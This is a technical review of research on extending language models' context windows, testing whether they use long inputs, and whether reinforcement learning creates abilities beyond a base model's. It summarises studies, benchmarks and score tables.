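There may be a limit to what changes to RoPE can achieve. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) analyse a single attention head, which needs the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring positions. Over long distances, however, the contribution of these pairs fluctuates like noise and can make an irrelevant token score higher than a relevant one. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison can't both distinguish neighbouring positions and avoid this noise. A whole model has many heads that can specialise, so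 the proof doesn't set a maximum for its context window. Changing the strength of the fast pairs without training still raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3 8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B, though these are the best results among 49 task settings.

### Why do current recipes use so much more data?

Developers have recently used far more than 5 billion tokens. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of fully open models from a group of Swiss institutions. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

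| | Llama 2 7B (Fu and colleagues) | Apertus 1.5 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence length before extension | 4K | 8K | 8K |
| Longest training sequence | 80K | 256K | 256K |
| Data for the extension | 5 billion tokens | 50–63 billion in each of four steps | 117 billion tokens |
| Route | Directly to full length | 32K, 64K, 128K, 256K | Directly to full length |
| Position encoding | Higher RoPE base | Higher RoPE base and scaling factor | No change |

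Trinity Large needs no rescaling because three of every four attention layers use RoPE but attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, while the fourth attends to the whole input without position encoding. After training at 256K tokens, the model scored 0.994 on a retrieval test at that length, 0.976 at 512K, a length it had never trained on, and 0.42 at a million. Sirovatka and colleagues found no benefit from lengthening the context window in stages.

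Apertus 1.5 also trains on exercises designed for long context. The model has to count how often certain words occur in a long document, put shuffled sections back in order, or find a fact among similar decoys. These exercises take up 4 to 6 billion tokens per step, including the documents themselves. The model learns to produce only the answers, which make up well under 1% of those tokens.

These budgets are consistent with Fu and colleagues' hypothesis. Most of the Apertus tokens come from the same mix used at the end of pretraining, and only about 18 to 24 billion per step are long documents, exercises and other additions. The average document in Trinity's extension data is only about 3,300 tokens long. The totals are also only roughly 1% of pretraining for both Trinity Large and the smaller Apertus model. Neither team reports how well a much smaller budget would have worked, so their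 choices show what developers consider safe rather than how much training the model needs. Trinity's score at 512K, a length it wasn't trained on, supports the hypothesis for retrieval.

The question is open for harder uses of long text. Xu and colleagues included the exercises explicitly to train abilities that depend on distant information, which suggests they didn't expect those abilities to carry over without such training. After the extension, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 85.9% on RULER at 8K but only 54.8% at 256K. Longer versions of these tasks are harder in themselves, so part of that drop would probably remain however well the model used its window. Researchers could test the question directly by extending one copy of a base model with 5 billion tokens and another with 200 billion, then comparing them on retrieval and on tasks that combine many distant facts.

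### Trade-offs between short and long inputs

Extending the context window usually makes a model slightly worse on short inputs. Position Interpolation raised LLaMA's perplexity on mathematical texts by 0.01 to 0.05 within the original window, probably because it packs the old positions more tightly. The choice of training data can do more harm. Fu and colleagues found that adding more books, an obvious source of long text, improved prediction on short passages from books but worsened it on code. Choosing longer documents within every source avoided nearly all of this harm. Their 7B model scored 43.3 on MMLU, within the range of 37.9 to 44.8 for three other extended versions of Llama 2 7B, but they give no score for the original model in that comparison, so it is unclear how much extension changed the score.

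The opposite problem, in which later fine-tuning weakens long-context performance, can be much larger. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the smaller Apertus model's RULER score at 128K fell from 61.5% to 18.9%. A further round of fine-tuning on long inputs brought it back to 59.5%. The larger model's score fell less at 128K, from 61.8% to 54.1%, but at 256K it fell from 51.0% to 12.0%. A developer who tested only the final model on short prompts would miss such a loss. Testing only after ordinary fine-tuning might lead them to conclude wrongly that the extension had never worked.

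## Can models use the long inputs they accept?

The Apertus scores showed that a model can do much worse at 256,000 tokens than at 8,000, even when both lengths fit in its context window. How far the score falls depends heavily on the task. Finding one sentence in a long document is much easier than keeping track of every change the document describes.

### Finding one fact

The simplest test, needle in a haystack, checks whether a model can find one sentence planted in a long text. Fu and colleagues gave their extended Llama models this kind of test. Failure is informative, since a model that can't find a sentence can't reason from it either. Success shows much less because, as Jain and Velingker (2026) point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, the model can ignore the rest of the text once it has found the planted sentence.

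RULER adds more needles, along with tasks such as following a chain of variables and counting common words. It also defines effective context length as the longest input at which a model's score stays above a fixed pass mark. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) cites RULER's 2024 finding that the effective length of most models rarely exceeded half the length their developers claimed.

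In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the planted sentence, so a model can succeed by matching words. NoLiMa (2025) keeps this shared wording to a minimum. For example, a text might mention that Maria's balcony faces the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in Paris. The model has to find the sentence and also know where the tower is. A low score therefore points to a length problem only if the model can answer the same question about a short text.

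Leading models now do very well on simple retrieval from long inputs. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored close to the maximum on a set of such tasks with inputs of 512,000 tokens. The best open models scored above 90% at 128,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra also scored high on OpenAI's long-conversation test, which measures retrieval but is harder than finding one planted sentence.

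### Length problem or reasoning problem?

When a model fails on a long document, researchers can look for the cause by asking the same question with no document, with only the passages needed to answer it, and with those passages inside documents of several lengths. The following results for two models are invented.

| What the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 20% | 20% |
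| The question and the needed passages | 90% | 60% |
| A document of 32,000 tokens | 80% | 58% |
| A document of 128,000 tokens | 45% | 54% |

Model B scores higher on the longest documents, but A is the better reasoner. When the input contains only relevant text, A scores 90% and B scores 60%. On the longest documents, A drops to 45% and B to 54%. Better use of long inputs could therefore raise A's score by up to 45 points and B's by about 6. The first row shows how often each model can answer from memory, without any document. If A had scored 40% there, its 45% would mean that the long document was hardly helping.

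Which model has the longer effective context length depends on the pass mark. Model A's is 32,000 tokens at both 75% and 50%, while model B has none at 75% but reaches 128,000 tokens at 50%.

The same controls help to interpret the effects of post-training. Suppose post-training raised B's score to 75% with the passages alone and to 69% at 128,000 tokens. B's long-document score would have risen by 15 points, but it would still lose 6 points from length, so post-training would have improved its ability to answer the questions but not its ability to handle length.

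Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, ran such controls on models that are now old. They split ordinary test problems into the information and the question, then put irrelevant essays in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%, so failure to find the information can't explain most of the drop.

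To remove the distraction, they then blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed. Llama still lost 19.6 points on GSM8K and 50 on a coding test. It also lost up to 20 points when they put blank space before the problem and kept the information next to the question. Rotary position encoding depends only on distance, so this second loss must come from the extra tokens, even though they were blank. The larger models of the time lost less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K with 30,000 blank tokens and 1 point on MMLU.

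Prompting recovered much of the loss. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant information, then gave it only that copy and the question in a fresh prompt. On GSM8K problems stretched to about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored on the original short problems. This is clearly elicitation, because the model could already do both the retrieval and the arithmetic. The method only works when the model can tell which passages matter.

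### Evidence in many places

Real questions about long documents often depend on several passages. Qin and colleagues built a benchmark called LURCH from 6,550 such questions, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and measured three properties of each question. For a document of $L$ tokens, let $S$ be the number of tokens in the needed passages and $H$ the distance in tokens from the start of the first passage to the end of the last. Then

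$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

Scope is the share of the document that the model needs. Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last needed passages. Suppose a document of 100,000 tokens contains two needed passages of 300 tokens each, with 49,700 tokens between them. Its scope is 0.6% and its dispersion is $49{,}700/99{,}400$, or 0.5. If the passages were 400 tokens apart, scope would be unchanged and dispersion would be about 0.004.

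Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Finding which of two films came out first, for example, requires looking up two dates and comparing them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is two.

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models. The four models averaged about 85%. They estimated that scores fell by 2.0 points between documents at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length for their task when the evidence was widely dispersed, and by 1.1 points when it was localised. Qin and colleagues describe the first decline as sharp and the second as relatively stable, but both are small. The 0.9-point difference between them is statistically significant.

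Scope and depth mattered about as much as length. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of scope lowered the score by 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for depth, 1.7 for length and 1.1 for dispersion. The effects also add up. Questions that were above the median on all three properties, without being extreme on any, scored 5.4 points below the average for their task, while questions that were above the median on none of them scored 2.2 points above that average.

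This is good evidence that documents of equal length can differ in difficulty, but weaker evidence of why. Questions with scattered evidence may be harder in other ways, and adding the three properties to task, model and length only slightly improved predictions. The study also can't detect losses that occur before 32,000 tokens, and much of the decline that Du and colleagues saw in small models came within the first 7,000. Qin and colleagues used two of the controls to choose their questions, dropping those that a model could answer without the document and, where a source didn't mark the evidence, those that a model couldn't answer reliably from the needed passages. But the four tested models always received the full document, so their scores don't separate the effects of length from those of reasoning.

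### Searching the whole input

Jain and Velingker's benchmark, PredicateLongBench, makes the search itself hard. In the main task, the model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter words, or 128,000 tokens, and has to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. In one variation, it has to find the longest such run. The answer is the same five words, but the model also has to rule out anything longer. Another variation adds eight near misses, each with two words swapped. The table gives accuracy with high reasoning effort.

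| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run in order | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find five words, near misses scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find five words, near misses next to the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

All four tasks have inputs of about the same length, so length alone can't explain the differences. The last two rows also use the same kind of near miss. Near misses next to the answer probably mark out a part of the list worth checking, and the models can then pick the right run. When the near misses are scattered, the models fail to locate the answer. In the wrong responses, even the first word was incorrect.

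Scores can depend strongly on the output limit. Jain and Velingker limited responses to 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when they used shorter words, which put 60,000 words into the same number of tokens. But a higher limit doesn't always help. When they gave Opus four times the limit on five questions it had failed, it either ran out again or refused to answer after 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

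These models are several generations old, and a short program could solve every version of the task, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model with coding tools can do. But they show that a model with near-perfect scores on needle tests may be unable to check a long input thoroughly.

### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

LEAPS compares base models with their post-trained versions on several uses of a long input. Yen and colleagues test retrieval, which they call "recall", and two other abilities. In state tracking, the model works out the result of many changes. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, lists a long series of swaps, and asks where the balls on one table ended up. A longer list of swaps gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In pattern learning, the model predicts a new case from many earlier ones, such as a chess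 player's next move from that player's past games. These predictions should improve with a longer record of games if the model uses the input well, because it has more to learn from.

The effect of post-training is easy to see on two existing kinds of test. The recall score averages several retrieval tasks, and GraphWalks tests whether the model can trace connections through a long list of links. The post-trained versions of Gemma and Kimi are instruction-tuned, while those of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron are reasoning models. Each cell gives the base model's score followed by the post-trained model's.

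| Model | Recall, 128K | GraphWalks, 8K | GraphWalks, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.8 → 99.1 | 37.7 → 75.1 | 9.7 → 42.7 |
| Kimi Linear | 97.7 → 98.4 | 16.9 → 68.5 | 4.3 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98.1 → 93.8 | 28.8 → 78.3 | 27.9 → 78.3 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 77.0 → 52.0 | 6.5 → 49.4 | 0.4 → 27.8 |

Three of the four base models could already find planted facts at 128,000 tokens almost every time, so they had this ability before post-training. GraphWalks scores rose a lot after post-training, but they also rose at 8,000 tokens, which suggests the models mainly got better at the task or at answering in the right form. Whether Gemma and Kimi also got better at handling length depends on the measure. Kimi's score fell by about 13 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens both before and after post-training, but the base model kept a quarter of its 8,000-token score, while the tuned model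 kept 80%.

Some of these scores are weak evidence about long-context ability. Four versions of the older Qwen3 scored zero on recall at 128,000 tokens, and all four scored exactly 29.0 on GraphWalks. An empty answer probably scores about 29, and if so, Nemotron's rise to 27.8 is not a sign of ability. On MRCR, a test of finding one reply in a long conversation, every base model scored zero even at 8,000 tokens. A model with near-perfect recall can probably find the reply, so the bare prompt or the required format more likely caused the zeros.

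Yen and colleagues put the scores for their new tasks on a common scale, where 0 is the average over all models and lengths and 1 is one standard deviation better. Each cell again lists the base model first.

| Model | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.65 → 0.31 | −0.20 → −0.46 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.40 |
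| Kimi Linear | 0.20 → −0.15 | −0.41 → −0.36 | 0.05 → 0.41 | −0.37 → −0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.46 → 0.97 | −0.20 → −0.93 | 0.44 → −0.44 | −0.01 → −1.26 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 0.11 → 0.05 | −0.48 → −1.06 | 0.16 → −0.55 | −0.15 → −0.32 |

Instruction tuning had mixed and mostly small effects at 128,000 tokens. The reasoning models did clearly worse than their base models at that length, and Yen and colleagues conclude that current post-training can weaken abilities other than reasoning.

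The limit on output length could be a less worrying explanation for the state-tracking results. The reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens in which to think. Post-training helped Qwen3.5 on 8,000-token inputs, where it could write out most of the swaps, and hurt it at every greater length. In one failed attempt at the cups task with a 128,000-token input, a Qwen model was still copying the list at swap 817 when it ran out of tokens. Doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens didn't help, but that is still much shorter than the input.

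The base models also did poorly. On state tracking at 128,000 tokens, all four scored close to what simple guessing strategies get, about −0.40. A base model that guesses will beat a reasoning model that never answers, so the gap is poor evidence that post-training destroyed a skill. The reasoning model is still worse to use under that limit.

Pattern learning is more of a concern, because Qwen3.5 did worse than its base model even at 8,000 tokens. Unfinished answers may again be part of the cause, but reasoning can also lead a model to a bad rule. On a task about market data, GPT-OSS 120B checked two examples, inferred that the answer was always the last number in the row, and ignored the rest of the input. Instruction tuning doesn't always do harm, though. It raised the smaller Gemma 4 12B's pattern-learning score at 128,000 tokens from −0.05 to 0.32.

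Leading commercial models do much better, but their scores also fall as inputs get longer. On state tracking, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost equal at 8,000 tokens (2.07 and 2.04), but at 128,000 Sol scored 1.28 and Flash 0.52. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than guessing on the cups task and two similar ones. Yen and colleagues told models not to use code for state tracking, and they didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best results today are probably higher.

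### Reinforcement learning on long inputs

Training on long-document questions might help if models can find information but use it poorly. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model with reinforcement learning on 14,100 such questions. The inputs averaged 34,000 tokens and reached 120,000. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the document.

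| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR (find one reply in a long conversation) | 51.3 | 83.0 |
| CorpusQA (combine figures from many documents) | 71.6 | 81.3 |
| LongBench v2 (varied long-document questions) | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Frames (questions that need several facts) | 70.3 | 74.8 |
| DocMath (calculate from documents) | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| LongBench question answering | 67.1 | 70.4 |

The average gain across the six tests is 9.9 points, but MRCR accounts for more than half of it. Scores on the other five rose by an average of 5.5 points. The training data also included searches for items hidden in dialogues, so MRCR's type of task wasn't new to the model. The researchers say the largest gains came on the longest inputs, but MRCR's inputs average only 36,500 tokens, compared with 92,800 for CorpusQA.

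The gains carried over unevenly to other tasks. On LongMemEval, which asks about earlier conversations, the score rose from 60.8 to 76.4, although here too the training data included dialogues. Scores on four tests of memory in tool-using agents changed by between −1.9 and +5.8 points. Scores on MMLU-Pro and on a set of hard science questions rose by less than one point. Training seems to have improved the model's use of supplied text more than its general reasoning.

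For inputs beyond 128,000 tokens, the researchers had the model read a document in pieces and keep notes. On MRCR conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, training raised the score from 4.2 to 22.5. Much of that improvement came from the first stage of ordinary long-document training, which raised the score to 17.1 before the model had practised note-taking. Since the model never had the whole conversation in its window, the improvement shows better reading and note-taking, not a longer effective context. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the whole input at once, scored 39.5.

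*LoongRL* (2025) provides more direct evidence of transfer to longer inputs. It reports that models trained on inputs of 16,000 tokens developed ways of reasoning that also worked at 128,000. This training can't have taught the models anything specific to positions beyond 16,000 tokens, so it must have improved a way of reasoning that they could already apply to longer inputs.

Other researchers are changing what the training rewards. Existing methods mostly reward the final answer or the extraction of relevant passages, according to *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which proposes rewarding how a model builds up and revises its evidence. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) focuses on the data and reports consistent gains from exercises in three complementary abilities.

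It is still unclear whether any of this creates a capability. *QwenLong-L1.5* surrounded each training question with irrelevant documents and discarded the question if a model then failed every attempt. If that model was no stronger than the one being trained, the latter could already answer all the remaining questions given enough attempts, and training mostly made rare successes common. Testing the model on only the needed passages, before and after training, would show how much of the gain came from handling length and how much from answering the questions better.

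## Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond its base?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is the most closely tested case of post-training. Because a program can check the answers, researchers can draw thousands of samples from a model before and after training and see which problems it ever solves. They have some reason to hope for new abilities, because programs trained by reinforcement learning found their own strategies in board games such as Go and beat the best human players. But a language model starts from human text instead of random play, and training can only reward answers the model already produces.

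### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and three general Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

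A model can raise its average score and still solve fewer problems. In an invented example, half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard.

| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Ideal reward tilting could never make a model worse at solving a problem, because it raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem. But real training adjusts parameters that all problems share, so strengthening a habit that helps with easy problems can make the model less likely to try the approach that hard ones need. In one of the runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Less varied output was only part of the cause, since the trained model still trailed the base model when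 they sampled from it more randomly.

Many of the problems that a model appears to learn to solve through reinforcement learning are ones it could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the model before this training was right in 23.5% of attempts and solved each of the 29 problems within 64 attempts.

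Pass@k can also detect an expansion in what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers, and its score stayed well above its base model's as the number of attempts grew. Their results are therefore good evidence that these reinforcement learning runs mostly made existing solutions more frequent. They left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base.

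### Lucky guesses and longer runs

A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Coding tests, where lucky guesses are very unlikely, showed the same crossover. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result, although the AIME sample is tiny.

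ProRL (2025), a project at Nvidia, addressed the other objection by training for much longer. It penalises drift from a reference model but periodically replaces that reference with a newer version of the model, so the model can keep changing. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training raised a one-in-a-billion chance of success to about one in 50,000. A second round, with the resulting model as the new reference, would raise it to about 33%, provided the model produced the answer at least occasionally.

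Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's models in *The Invisible Leash?*, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL. The table shows how many questions the second version of the trained model and its starting model each solved at least once.

| | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model solved | 9 | 39 |
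| Only the starting model solved | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solved | 127 | 666 |

The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model didn't, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. If the models were equally able, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the imbalance. Lucky guesses and errors in checking answers might explain at least part of it. On AIME, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model scored 93.3% and the first version of ProRL scored 83.3%, but random guessing would solve almost every problem in that many attempts. A model whose answers vary more has an advantage on such a test even if it doesn't reason better.

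The effects of long training are clearer on the puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the trained model and its starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. Long training may therefore have added a few abilities, but it also made some solutions harder to reach. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison doesn't show what equally long training would do for a base model.

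Wu and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on the same problems using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt on Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning model scored 55.2%, below both the fine-tuned model (66.9%) and the original model (63.2%). Since both methods used the same problems, the choice of problems can't fully explain this loss.

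### Starting before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. On the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

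This contrast doesn't overturn the finding by Yue and colleagues. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@32 of 48%, so rare solutions would hardly show up in this test, and Yue's trained models also beat their base models at small numbers of attempts. Yue's mathematics comparisons started from base models with no separate fine-tuning stage and still showed narrowing, though modern base models may have seen many worked solutions in pretraining. The gains reported by Bansal and colleagues also leave out some of their earliest runs, which failed to improve.

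Pretraining seems to limit how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Checkpoints that solved more problems within a given number of attempts before reinforcement learning performed better after it. On competition mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large.

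### Can it combine skills?

It is hard to know which mathematical skills a model had before training, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented new skills to test. They wrote functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and trained a model to predict the output of each one. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle new combinations, including chains of more than two functions. Fine-tuning on the same data didn't have this effect, and neither did reinforcement learning on single functions.

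The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already had the basic skills for it. A blog summary of the study, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the untrained model caught up on pass@k as attempts increased for problems with one function and, to a lesser extent, two. With three or more, the trained model kept a large lead. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks that base models could already solve fairly often.

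In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) had even more control because they pretrained a model from scratch on known chains of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do in practice, at least in artificial tasks.

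A model can improve on longer chains of problems by becoming more accurate on each part, without learning to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on ordinary problems. If the parts were independent, raising accuracy on each from 74% to 89% would produce the whole difference.

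Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated combination from length by representing each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. Their trained models also solved problems whose trees had shapes absent from training. This is better evidence of recombination, although the models remained weak on trees with most of their operations on the right-hand side.

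#### Practising the parts is not enough

In *OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematics, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills they had practised separately but mostly failed problems that needed both. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues tested this more systematically, training some models on single data-structure operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list, and others on sequences of operations.

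Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The pattern held for three model families and, in a small pilot, for requests that needed several calls to software tools. Training on sequences helped only modestly when a task needed a skill that was absent from training.

He and colleagues explain the gap with a bound on the chance of failing a sequence:

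$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, and $C$ measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that come up in a sequence. With perfect coverage, $C$ equals the number of steps, so with a 1% error rate, at most 30% of 30-step sequences fail. If one situation is ten times rarer in training than in the sequences, $C$ can be ten times larger, which would raise the bound to an uninformative 300%.

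#### When no complete solution appears

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a result that seems to conflict with Yuan's. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic with made-up symbols, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Accuracy on these chains rose substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two problems. Otherwise it didn't rise at all, even though the model could do the individual problems.

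Another of their experiments tested whether a model would invent a method. Half the problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forward. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed each model one or both methods.

| Methods shown | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
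|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned which one to use for each kind of problem and became more accurate at carrying it out. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suited its method, but it never learned the forward method and stayed at about 12% on the rest. These gains are large, but learning to choose between two methods the model already uses is elicitation.

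The two studies began training on problems of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems, which their model could sometimes solve before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts, so a model that had never seen a chain may have produced no complete solutions to reward.

### Three starting points

Qu (2026) generalises this explanation in *Primitives and Paths*, asking whether a model can carry out each component skill when told to and whether its samples ever contain a complete solution.

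| Regime | Component skills | Complete solutions | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Present | Appear in samples | Reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Present | Very rare or absent | Reinforcement learning if it can reach a solution, otherwise combined examples or easier problems first |
| Acquisition-limited | Missing or unreliable | Very rare or absent | Training on the missing skills first |

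The regimes resemble those of Li and Liu, except that the component skills are measured separately. Qu tested them on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem used two to four operations, including both F and G. The program rewarded an answer only if every intermediate step was right, so a lucky guess was very unlikely to be rewarded.

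Qu varied what each model learned before reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three training runs.

| Earlier training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
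| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then didn't improve the two Qwen models, which supports the idea that knowing the parts isn't enough. After a hundred combined examples, it did improve them. In several cases it raised not only reliability but also the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). For Qwen2.5, this share rose from 53.3% to 97.1% after 300 combined examples.

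Gemma improved without any combined examples. Qu later found that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, or roughly one success in 20,000 samples. At that rate, the 9,600 samples on the new problems would probably have contained no success. Again, whether training created or elicited this ability depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. Either way, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from almost zero to about half.

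The evidence that complete solutions must be reachable is strong for this task, but the evidence about component skills is weaker. Models that had practised G only inside combined examples scored at most 1% when asked to apply it alone, yet they used it in complete solutions. Testing each skill separately can therefore miss one that a model can use in context, and Qu acknowledges that measuring the components has not yet been shown to improve predictions. Practising G separately did seem to help, since models that had done so finished far ahead when given 300 combined examples. The account fits the conflicting studies well, but it has not yet been tested on larger models or natural problems.

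### What carries over to instructions and long inputs

Much of the improvement in instruction following looks like amplification, because the models that Peng and colleagues trained could already satisfy many more prompts when given more attempts. Writing a story with sentences from A to Z may be composition-limited for the 12 models that failed it every time. If so, reinforcement learning on the full task would give them almost nothing to learn from, and it might be better to start with shorter stories from A to E.

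The gains from *QwenLong-L1.5* on long inputs probably belong to the same regime. The results on sequences suggest that developers should train models to combine distant facts as well as to find each one. Researchers could measure the two conditions by asking the model for each fact separately and then sampling its answers to the full question.

The comparison with mathematics does not hold where success is harder to check. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each bad answer, independently each time, a model that never succeeds would appear to solve 63% of problems within 100 attempts and almost all of them within 1,000. Real judges can be much worse. In the *LIFT* study, the judge accepted more than half of the responses that human annotators rejected. Programs make fewer mistakes when checking word counts and keywords, but they can accept a response that ignores the request.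 Answers to questions about long documents can also be easy to guess.

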